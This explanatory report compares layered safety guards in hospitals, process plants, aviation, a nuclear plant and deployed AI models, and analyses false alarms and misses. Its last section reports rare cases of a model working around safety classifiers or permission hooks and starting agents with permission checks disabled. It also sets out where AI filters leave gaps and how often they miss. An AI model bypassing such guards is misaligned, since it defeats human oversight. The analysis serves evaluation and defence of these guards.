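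Suppression hides alarms that follow from a fault the operator already knows about. When a cooling-water pump stops, for example, the control system can show one alarm for the pump and hide the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that follow. But this can also hide a second fault with the same symptoms. If a pipe also bursts, the low-flow alarm that would have revealed it stays hidden. A faulty sensor that reports a working pump as stopped could also hide these alarms. Engineers can limit these risks by ending the suppression after a set time, or by hiding only alarms that appear in the expected order.

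Sowan's team used a simpler version of this idea when they switched off the alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, because another alarm for irregular heartbeats already covered it. This removed about two alarms per patient per day. Identifying such a duplicate is much easier than predicting every consequence of a fault in a chemical plant, so the hospital results are weak evidence of how well suppression would work there.

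### Checking an alarm against a second signal

A loose electrode can trigger the same alarm as a stopped heart, because the monitor detects no heartbeat in either case. If a blood pressure sensor still shows a regular pulse, the alarm is almost certainly false. Requiring both signals to indicate a stopped heart before the alarm sounds is a two-out-of-two vote, which reduces false alarms but risks missing more real emergencies.

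*Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an earlier method, by Aboukhalil and colleagues, that checked heart rhythm alarms against blood pressure. It suppressed 59.7% of false alarms and no true ones, except for ventricular tachycardia, where it suppressed 9.4% of true alarms. This is probably because the heart can still pump some blood during ventricular tachycardia, so a pulse does not rule it out.

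In 2015 PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, held a public competition to build better filters for false alarms. According to *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, the recordings came from four hospitals and three monitor manufacturers. Each had two heart signals and at least one pulse signal, and experts had labelled each alarm true or false. Entrants could study 750 recordings, and the organisers tested their programs on another 500 that they kept secret.

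The competition had one category for programs that decided as soon as the alarm occurred and another for programs that could use a further 30 seconds of data. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winning entries removed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones in the first category, and 80% of false alarms and 1% of true ones in the second.

The scoring rule counted each lost true alarm as heavily as five false alarms that remained:

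score = 100 × (true alarms kept + false alarms removed) / (true alarms kept + false alarms removed + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms lost)

The next table applies the winners' error rates to 1,000 hypothetical alarms. Of these, 110 are true, roughly the same share as among the alarms that nurses checked at UCSF.

| | Decides at once | Waits 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms removed, out of 890 | 783 | 712 |
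| True alarms lost, out of 110 | 9 | 1 |
| Precision of the remaining alarms | 49% | 38% |
| Score | 85 | 82 |

The faster filter gets the better score here, even though it loses about eight more true alarms. If 400 of the 1,000 alarms were true, the slower filter would score higher, 86 to 79. A hospital therefore cannot choose a filter by its competition score alone, because the ranking depends on how common true alarms are.

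It also depends on how much worse a lost alarm is than a false one. With 110 true alarms, the faster filter removes about nine more false alarms for each extra true alarm it loses. Few doctors would accept that exchange for a stopped heart, though they might for a brief rhythm disturbance that rarely needs treatment. Waiting also delays help for every real emergency by 30 seconds.

These figures come from recordings, so they do not show how nurses would respond to a filter. The experiments on trust suggest that nurses would follow more of the remaining alarms but might also check patients less often when the monitor is silent, and the filter makes silence slightly less safe.

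### Evidence about harm

Mammone concludes that the new oxygen settings were safe. The unit that adopted them had six cardiac arrests or cases of acute breathing failure in the six months before the change and three in the six months after. The comparison unit went from three to one. With so few events, the true rate in the first unit could have fallen by about 90% or more than doubled.

Ruppel and colleagues reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none linked to alarms before or after they installed the software. The period after installation included 659 patients, so by the 3/n rule the true rate of such events could still be as high as about one patient in 220. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a study in which a children's unit widened its heart and breathing alarm limits by about 15% and cut unneeded alarms by up to 43%, apparently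 without harm. The review still warns against treating fewer alarms as proof of safer care, because studies rarely measure what happens to patients.

Mammone also cites a study by Taenzer and colleagues in which emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care fell after a ward introduced continuous oxygen monitoring, with alarm settings chosen to avoid nuisance alarms. The ward had not had this monitoring before, so the benefit may have come from adding a guard rather than removing alarms.

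A trial large enough to settle the question would be expensive. Mammone's two units together had 13 arrests and breathing emergencies in a year. A trial would need about 630 such events to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise, which would mean following roughly 86 similar units for a full year. It would need even more units to allow for differences between them.

Major accidents in process plants are rarer than cardiac arrests in intensive care, so a plant could not realistically judge an alarm review by counting accidents. It could instead stage the same faults on a simulator with the old and new alarms, and measure how often and how quickly operators find the cause. The faults should include some that the new settings might hide, such as a burst pipe just after a pump stops.

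## Accidents involving alarm floods and contradictory guards

Accident investigators can often reconstruct what each guard detected, what signal it gave and how people reacted. In the four accidents described here, most of the guards worked as designed, and the harm came partly from how their signals and actions combined.

### Milford Haven refinery, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the unit that broke heavy oil into lighter products. The disturbance had upset that unit too. A valve on the outlet of one of its columns had closed when the column ran low on liquid, and it stayed shut when liquid flowed in again.

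The control system indicated that the valve was open when it was closed. The column filled up, and the excess went to the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. Liquid overfilled a drum there and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23, more than four hours after the lightning strike. The explosion injured 26 people but killed nobody.

HSE's investigation found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is 25 a minute, about 25 times the rate that engineers now call an alarm flood. The system had 2,040 alarms, 87% of them high priority. If the alarms in those last minutes had the same mix, about 240 of the 275 were high priority. The operators did not pick out the alarm for a high level in the flare drum, which pointed directly to the danger.

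HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several other failings. The control room screens gave no overview of the process, so operators could not easily compare the flow into the column with the flow out of it. Engineers had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

HSE recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms, including those for flare systems, from the rest, and that a plant have no more alarms than an operator can monitor. It also said that the safety of a plant should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. In practice, this means the most important alarms need an automatic trip as a backup. The accident was one of the reasons for EEMUA's alarm guide.

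Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. The display would still have shown a closed valve as open, and the operators had already had several hours to find the fault before the final flood of alarms. But a clear alarm for the flare drum would have given them a reason to stop the unit without first working out which valve had stuck.

### Aeroperú flight 603, 1996

On 2 October 1996, a Boeing 757 of the Peruvian airline Aeroperú took off from Lima at night with 70 people on board. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*, maintenance staff had taped over three static ports (the small openings through which an aircraft measures outside air pressure) before washing and polishing the plane, and nobody had removed the tape.

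The aircraft was protected against a single faulty instrument. According to the NTSB, the American accident investigator, each pilot's display on the 757 has its own computer, probes and ports, and the standby airspeed indicator has a separate set. One polishing job defeated all three sets, which makes this a common-cause failure.

The cockpit recording shows that the altimeters stuck just after take-off and a windshear alarm sounded three times in calm air. Messages about the rudder and the trim then kept appearing throughout the flight. Albright explains in *case study aeroperu 603* that both messages can result from false or conflicting airspeed readings, so they were an indirect sign of the real fault. The crew spent several minutes working through the checklists for them.

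The pilots knew early on that they couldn't trust their altimeters, and asked the controller for their altitude. The controller's figure matched the cockpit's because it came from the aircraft's own transponder, which took its altitude from the same blocked ports. But the controller's speed figure came from the aircraft's movement across the radar screen. At first the cockpit showed about 80 knots less than the radar, and later about 150 knots more. Wind and altitude can make the two speeds differ, but they would not easily explain such a swing.

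About 15 minutes into the flight, the overspeed warning sounded. The engines were already at idle, and the crew had raised the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag. A little over two minutes later, the stall warning began to shake the control column. Pilots correct an overspeed by slowing down, but they correct a stall by lowering the nose and gaining speed.

The table shows which signals depended on the blocked ports.

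| Signal | What it relied on | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeters | Static ports | No |
| Airspeed indicators and overspeed warning | Static ports and forward-facing tubes | No |
| Altitude on the controller's screen | Static ports, through the transponder | No |
| Speed on the controller's screen | Radar | Yes, as speed over the ground |
| Stall warning | Vanes that measure the angle of the airflow | Yes |
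| Radio altimeter and terrain alarm | Radio waves reflected from the surface | Yes |

The tape caused a false overspeed warning. It also contributed to the stall warning, because the crew tried to slow an aircraft that was not flying too fast and brought it close to a real stall. The copilot said that they were stalling, but the captain insisted that the warning was "fictitious".

About three minutes after the stall warning began, the terrain alarm sounded 22 times in 45 seconds. The pilots believed they were about 10,000 feet above the sea, and the controller again confirmed this from the transponder. Less than 40 seconds before the left wing hit the water, the controller gave their altitude for the last time, as 9,700 feet. The aircraft rose briefly, rolled over and crashed, killing everyone on board.

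The false speed and altitude readings are consistent with each other. An airspeed indicator calculates speed from the difference between the pressure in a forward-facing tube and the static pressure. By the standard formula, an aircraft flying at 260 knots at sea level would show roughly 475 knots if its instruments received the static pressure found at 9,500 feet. The captain's instruments showed 450 knots and 9,500 feet. It is less clear why altimeters that stuck at take-off later moved, and Albright found too little information to explain some of the earlier changes in indicated speed.

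Peruvian investigators named the failure to remove the tape as the main cause. They also blamed the captain for not following the procedure for terrain alarms and not noticing the radio altimeter, and the copilot for not being more insistent. SKYbrary's *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996* notes that tests after the accident found that the radio altimeters, the stall warning and the terrain alarm worked. But by the time these correct alarms sounded, the crew had heard false ones for a quarter of an hour. In the experiments on system-wide trust, a single bad aid made people slower to believe good ones.

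Trusting the majority of the signals would have made matters worse, because the cockpit altimeters and the controller's screen all showed a safe height, and only the terrain alarm and the radio altimeter contradicted them. To resolve the conflict, the pilots needed to know which signals shared a source. Albright suggests that pilots gain time to work this out by setting engine power and nose angle to memorised values that keep the aircraft flying safely, whatever the instruments show.

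Another 757 had crashed eight months earlier in similar circumstances. On Birgenair flight 301, something blocked the tube that supplied the captain's airspeed indicator. The FAA's *Boeing 757-200* recounts that the crew decided the overspeed warning was wrong and switched it off, but were still confused when the stall warning followed. They could not tell how fast they were flying just from knowing that one alarm was false. Albright describes bulletins issued between the two accidents that explained the rudder and trim messages and called for a new cockpit alert for conflicting airspeeds. Albright criticises the lack of urgency behind them.

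After the Aeroperú crash, the NTSB sent *Safety Recommendation A-96-141* (1996) to the American aviation regulator. The journalist Ramon Lopez reported that the agency recommended conspicuous warning flags on the covers that protect static ports during maintenance. Such flags make the original mistake less likely but do not help a crew already facing contradictory alarms.

Designers had still not fully dealt with that problem two decades later. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor for the angle of the airflow set off a false stall warning and several other alerts, and caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down. According to SKYbrary's *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*, the NTSB concluded that when Boeing assessed a failure of MCAS, it had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could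 affect pilots' responses. A simple rule such as "always believe the stall warning" would have helped the Aeroperú crew but been wrong in the 737 MAX accidents.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. They collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart, and both also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that first warns of nearby traffic, then tells the pilots to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

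The timings in the table come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account.

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | – | The controller starts to give an instruction to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend | The pilot starts to descend; TCAS instructs the crew to climb |
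| 29 | – | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster | – |
| 13 | The crew tells the controller that it is descending | – |
| 8 | – | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either guard alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, which lost about 1,100 feet in the last 36 seconds, would have passed below it. They would still have been closer than the rules allowed, because the controller had noticed the conflict too late.

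The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds before TCAS called for a climb, and the pilot began descending just as the TCAS instruction came. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and said the other aircraft was on the right, when it was on the left.

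The controller did not know that TCAS had called for a climb, because the system did not send its instructions to the control centre. The Boeing's crew reported its descent only 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS, in turn, did not receive the controller's instructions to the Tupolev's crew.

Other safeguards had already failed that night. Maintenance work in Zurich had switched off the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen and the main telephone lines. Controllers at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre received an alert about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. The Zurich controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years.

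#### Which instruction had priority

TCAS was designed so that a crew had to follow its instruction even if a controller had ordered something else. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as saying that the design allowed no other response. This is because TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. When it instructs one crew to descend, it relies on the other to climb or at least not descend, so a crew that does the opposite of its instruction defeats both instructions.

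The pilots' rules did not make this clear. BFU found that the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and the national rules and company procedures based on them, were incomplete, inconsistent and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ICAO's rules differently. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid, so a crew that read it could reasonably have thought that the controller's instructions took priority.

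Albright, in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, contrasts this with American rules, which clearly put TCAS first, but says that ICAO had no rule on priority. BFU's description is more damaging, because two crews that follow different rules may each be confident that they are right, whereas a crew that finds no rule at least knows that it must decide.

The BFU named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction as immediate causes. It listed the unclear rules and the staffing in Zurich as systemic causes. In 2003 ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

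#### Reversing an instruction

A priority rule helps only if crews obey it, so engineers also changed TCAS. The version in use in 2002 could reverse an instruction during an encounter, for example from "climb" to "descend", but not reliably when both aircraft moved in the same vertical direction and stayed within about 100 feet of each other in height, as they did at Überlingen.

A later version of TCAS, 7.1, detects when an aircraft is not following its instruction and reverses the instructions to both aircraft. At Überlingen, it could have told the Boeing's crew to climb and the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev was already descending on the controller's instruction, so its crew would then have had matching instructions from TCAS and the controller. European rules required version 7.1 in new aircraft from 2012 and in older ones from the end of 2015.

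A reversal must come early enough for the crew to respond. The Boeing took 12 seconds after its autopilot was switched off to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, and it would have needed time to stop descending before it could climb. The Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the controls five seconds before the collision, so if a reversal had come only then, both aircraft might have tried to climb.

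### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, 2011

At Fukushima Daiichi, a guard against one danger closed valves that operators needed open to deal with another. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, each of which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam rose from the reactor into tubes in a tank of water, condensed and flowed back by gravity. Each condenser had four motor-driven valves. Two were inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and ran on the plant's alternating current. The two outside ran on batteries.

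The pipes carried reactor steam outside the containment, so a broken pipe could release radioactive material. A guard measured the flow in them and closed all four valves if the flow was high enough to suggest a break. The designers also made the guard send the same closing signal if it lost its own battery power, because it could then no longer detect a break.

After the earthquake at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down and both condensers started automatically. Operators stopped them about 11 minutes later because, according to the plant's owner, TEPCO, the reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed. They then switched one condenser on and off by opening and closing a single outer valve. That valve was closed when the tsunami cut off the power at about 15:37.

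The guard was only one of the reasons cooling stopped. The operators had already switched off the condenser in the normal way, expecting to start it again a few minutes later. Then the battery power failed, which made the guard signal the other valves to close and turned off the lamps that showed the valves' positions. After that, opening the one valve the operators had been using would not have been enough to restart cooling.

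Some of the lamps came back on at about 18:18 and showed that the two outer valves of that condenser were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam from the condenser, but the steam soon stopped. A few minutes later they closed one valve again, fearing that the tank had run out of water, and they reopened it at about 21:30. Meanwhile, staff at the plant's emergency centre still believed that the condenser was working. TEPCO later estimated that the water in the reactor had fallen to the top of the fuel shortly after 18:00, so the first attempt to restart the condenser probably came too late to prevent damage.

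The government's investigation committee concluded that the condensers almost completely stopped working once the tsunami cut the power. It found that nobody on the shift had operated them before that day, and that managers and operators were slow to consider that the guard might have closed the valves. Staff at the emergency centre had no clear signal that cooling had stopped, and gave unit 1 less attention than it needed.

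#### Disputes about the valves

Investigators could not determine exactly how far the inner valves had closed. The valves needed alternating current to move, but the loss of battery power triggered the signal to close them. They would have stayed open if the alternating current failed first, but could have closed fully or partly before their motors stopped if the batteries failed first. The flood cut off both within minutes, and no record shows the exact order for each circuit.

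Later checks of the electrical circuits suggested that the inner valves of the condenser in use were partly open. An inspection in October 2011 found its tank about 65% full, against a normal level of about 80%. Some water had therefore boiled away, which suggests the condenser did some cooling after the tsunami, but much less than it could have. Neither finding shows the valves' positions at each moment of the evening.

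The parliament's commission disputed part of TEPCO's account of the period before the tsunami. Operators told the commission that they had stopped the condensers to check whether a leak was making the pressure fall, and it did not rule out that the earthquake had damaged a pipe. Japan's nuclear regulator re-examined the question in 2014 and found no evidence of a leak large enough to affect the accident. The dispute concerns why the operators closed the valves before the tsunami, not how the guard responded to the loss of power, which follows from its design.

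#### Safe for one hazard

Whether the valves should close on a loss of power depends on how likely a broken pipe is at that moment and how badly the reactor needs the condenser. As with deciding whether to answer an unreliable alarm, the choice depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, either leaving a broken pipe open or closing a sound one.

If only the guard's own circuit fails and the plant has other ways of cooling the reactor, closing the valves makes sense because shutting off an undamaged pipe does little harm. After the tsunami, the other cooling systems had failed too, so shutting off an undamaged pipe could be disastrous.

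Designers could instead leave valves where they are when power fails, or require positive evidence of a break before closing them. Both options would have kept more of the valves open at Fukushima, although neither would have opened the one that the operators had closed. Both would also make it harder to stop a leak if a pipe broke just as the power failed. A separate power supply for the condensers' valves and indicators would reduce this trade-off, as long as the same flood could not reach it.

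### Causes of the conflicts

The last three accidents involved conflicts with different causes, and a remedy for one would not necessarily have helped in another.

| Cause of the conflict | Accident | Main remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared faulty input | Aeroperú | Independent sensors, and a clear display of which signals share one | People must still work out which source is wrong |
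| Two authorities without a clear order | Überlingen | One priority rule that everybody knows | The guard with priority may be wrong |
| A safe state for one hazard that is unsafe for another | Fukushima | Weigh both hazards when choosing what happens on a loss of power | The better choice may change during an accident |

At Überlingen, both guards were responding to a real danger, so better sensors would not have settled which one had priority. A priority rule between the overspeed and stall warnings would be unreliable, because a sensor fault can make either one false. At Fukushima, more sensors for broken pipes would have made little difference if they had all lost power and then triggered the same closing signal.

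Milford Haven's operators had too many alarms rather than two that called for opposite actions, so the accident does not fit this classification. A flood can still make a conflict harder to resolve. The Aeroperú crew faced both, and the official investigators described repeated alarms that saturated and bewildered the pilots. Song and Kuchar's formal model of dissonance separates sensor errors from differences in logic, but the Überlingen accident also depended on which instruction the crew believed it had to obey.

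### What accident reports cannot count

Investigators study these events because they ended badly, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often guards conflict or how much risk a conflict adds. A crew that receives two opposite instructions and lands safely may file only a short report. If a guard closes a valve on a pipe that is in fact broken, there may be a repair but no inquiry.

Looking only at accidents can hide which response is safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TCAS and a controller give contradictory instructions on 1,000 flights. The crew follows TCAS on 800 of them and the controller on the other 200, and two flights in each group end in a collision. The accident files would contain two cases of each kind, although the risk would be 0.25% for crews that followed TCAS and 1% for those that followed the controller.

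Some of the missing cases are near misses. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Albright describes the circumstances as nearly identical to those at Überlingen, except that the pilots saw each other in time. The combination of events at Überlingen was therefore not unique. But investigators learned about the Japanese case because it injured people and was almost a disaster, and less dramatic contradictions are easier to miss.

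Official classifications can also hide conflicts. Sorting accidents by main cause would put Aeroperú under maintenance error and might leave its contradictory alarms uncounted. The Peruvian investigators listed personal errors by the pilots, whereas BFU, which stated that its purpose was prevention and not blame, also listed faults in rules and management. This difference partly reflects the investigators' approaches, so comparing such lists does not reliably show whether people or systems fail more often.

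Routine records could answer some of these questions. Flight recorders store TCAS instructions and the aircraft's movements, and control centres record what controllers say, so an airline and a control centre could together count how often TCAS and controllers conflict and which one crews follow. Nuclear operators have far fewer cases to study because reactors so rarely lose all power, so they have to test their guards on simulators and by cutting power to individual circuits while the reactor is shut down.

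## Measurements of layered safety filters on deployed AI models

A company that runs an AI model can log every request its filters block, so it can measure false alarms on far more cases than a hospital or an airline can. Misses are harder to count because a harmful request that no filter flags looks like any other request in the log. Miss rates usually come from test sets or from people paid to attack the filters. Most of the detailed figures below come from Anthropic, which built the filters it measured.

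### Where the filters sit

Companies place guards at several points around a language model.

| Guard | What it examines | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's request | Refuse it, or send it to a weaker model |
| Output filter | The answer, as the model writes it | Stop the answer |
| Probe | The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text | Send the exchange to a slower filter |
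| Scan of incoming material | Web pages, files and command output | Add a warning |
| Action check | The command an agent is about to run | Block it and give the reason |

Separate input and output filters can miss an answer that looks harmless on its own but is harmful as a reply to a particular request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The guards for medical flights followed the same principle by sharing facts as well as verdicts.

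A probe is much simpler than a classifier. For each token (a word or part of a word), it multiplies the activations a by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the resulting score into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

One flag stops an answer, so a long answer has many chances to trigger a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on the average of the last 16 scores. If 15 scores are −2 and one is 10, the average is −1.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%. The score of 10 alone would have given a probability above 99.9%.

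*Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes how OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model assesses. Sometimes the slower model runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, but part of a harmful answer may then reach the user before the system intervenes.

### Filters compared on the same items

Guards can differ widely on the same cases. One of the two *StepShield* monitors had about fourteen times the false alarm rate of the other, yet caught slightly less rogue behaviour.

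Filters with the same false alarm rate on one set of requests can have different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a classifier built on the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and a classifier about a third of that size. They set each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information about weapons. About 1.4% of these attempts succeeded against the probe, and it did better than the smallest classifier and almost as well as the Haiku one. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so a chemist would notice a difference between filters that all refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

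In the same test, combining the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Combining the two classifiers helped much less, because their scores on the attacks were more closely correlated. The probe uses different information from the classifiers, the kind of diversity that Lundteigen recommends for shutdown systems. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to test it, which tends to make the results look better, but equal weights did almost as well. They measured the correlation only on attacks, so it does not show whether the probe and the Haiku classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

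A model also refuses some requests because of its training or its system prompt, the written instructions a product gives it before a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of four models with and without the system prompt used on its website, and with the separate filters switched off. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer, without and with the system prompt | Harmless requests refused, without and with the system prompt |
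|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3%, 0.5% | 0%, 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7%, 1.5% | 0.09%, 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3%, 0.8% | 0.59%, 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1%, 0.5% | 0.01%, 0.59% |

For all four models, the extra instructions reduced misses and increased false alarms. The harmless requests all dealt with sensitive subjects, so refusals are probably rarer in ordinary conversation. The grading was also strict, and counted as harmful some replies that discouraged drug use but still included practical details.

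### What the second stage adds in Claude Code

Claude Code automatically allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder, so many of an agent's actions never reach its classifier. The classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands and web requests, against more than twenty default rules about what to block, including mass deletion and switching off logs.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic left out the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive one could not get a bad command approved. It left out command output because planted instructions tend to appear there. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it raised false alarms by blocking things that users had plainly asked for.

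Anthropic published error rates in March 2026 for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

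These figures imply that the second stage clears 1 − 0.4/8.5, or 95%, of the first stage's false alarms. It also wrongly clears (17 − 6.6)/(100 − 6.6), or 11%, of the real overreaching actions that the first stage caught. It wrongly clears only 4% of the artificial attempts that the first stage caught, perhaps because sending private data to a stranger is easier to recognise than a helpful agent going too far.

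In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 500 of them dangerous, the first stage would flag 467 dangerous actions and about 8,460 harmless ones, a precision of about 5%. The second stage would clear about 8,060 of the harmless actions and 52 of the dangerous ones, raising precision to 51%. It would therefore remove 155 false alarms for each dangerous action it lets through, or about 1,560 if only 50 of the actions were dangerous. The second stage is worth having if letting one dangerous action through does less harm than wrongly blocking that many harmless ones, so its value depends on the base rate as well as on the harm.

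This estimate of the trade-off between false alarms and misses is rough because the rise in misses from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six of the 52 actions. The false alarm rate comes from a much larger sample, but Anthropic's employees may not use the tool as customers do. Anthropic also does not state whether the 10,000 actions include those that pass automatically. If they do, the false alarm rate among actions the classifier examines is higher than 0.4%.

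In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent overwrites the history of that code. A second guard that blocked all such overwriting would catch this case, but it would also block overwriting that users had explicitly asked for.

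Some gaps lie between guards. The classifier does not read web pages or files, so it relies on the scan of incoming material to warn the agent about planted instructions. An attack has to get past both guards, and they are less likely to miss the same attack because they examine different things. But Anthropic gives no error rates for the scan, so readers cannot calculate the combined miss rate from its article. Another gap can open when the agent hands part of a task to a second agent, because the classifier would then treat the first agent's instructions as the user's. Anthropic therefore runs one check when the first agent delegates the task and another when the results come back.

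### Why a retry is cheaper than a stop

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. A false alarm then usually costs one extra attempt. If each block ended the session and the agent had to start again, the average number of actions needed to complete a task of N actions would be

((1 − p)^−N − 1) / p

where p is the false alarm rate. The table applies this formula at 0.4%, assuming independent errors and one extra action for each retry.

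| Length of task | Average actions if a block allows a retry | Average actions if a block ends the session |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.2 | 55 |
| 200 | 201 | 307 |
| 1,000 | 1,004 | about 13,500 |

An agent that saved its progress would lose less, but the difference still grows quickly with task length. A false alarm rate that is tolerable for short tasks can make long ones almost impossible to finish if each false alarm ends the run.

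Retries also give dangerous actions more chances to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 43% (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks a command once tends to block similar ones. The limit of three refusals in a row keeps the number of attempts small. If no user is present to take over at that point, Claude Code ends the process.

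An agent may also respond to a block by working around the guard. Anthropic found that, in rare cases during internal use, Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, apparently to finish the user's task. These cases, together with very rare ones in which the model started other agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. False alarms can reduce coverage when they lead an agent to work around a guard, as they do when plant operators bypass a shutdown system.

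### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from their training data, which a language model generates from written rules about what to allow. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier. The two scores then decide the outcome together:

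final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In Claude Code, the second stage can clear anything the first stage flags. In the system discussed here, by contrast, a high probe score can still lead to a refusal when the classifier's score is only moderate.

The researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what the filters would have done but does not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would examine about 55,000 and refuse about 500, clearing more than 99% of what it receives. A user with 20 exchanges a day would see a refusal once every 100 days on average, though users who ask about chemistry would probably see more.

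The 0.05% includes any requests that deserved refusal. The false alarm rate can't be much higher than that, but the share of refusals that were correct could be anywhere from very low to very high.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, "serious gap" means an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost | Serious gaps found |
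|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28 | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The researchers set each of the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, but the two designs refused different shares of real traffic. A false alarm rate measured on public conversations can therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in deployment.

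Most of the saving in compute comes from using a probe instead of a small classifier as the first stage. In the design with two classifiers, the small one needs about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but it checks all traffic, while the larger one checks about 10%. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, the average across all traffic is 0.33 units for the small classifier and 0.10 for the larger one. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.43 total. A probe adds almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations it uses. The researchers estimate that, for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With a probe as the first stage, the classifier checks only 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, or about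 an eighth of the two-classifier total.

The improvement in coverage is less certain than the saving. Testers found one serious gap in 198,000 attempts on the last design, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate. That difference could easily be due to chance. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards for testers over the course of testing.

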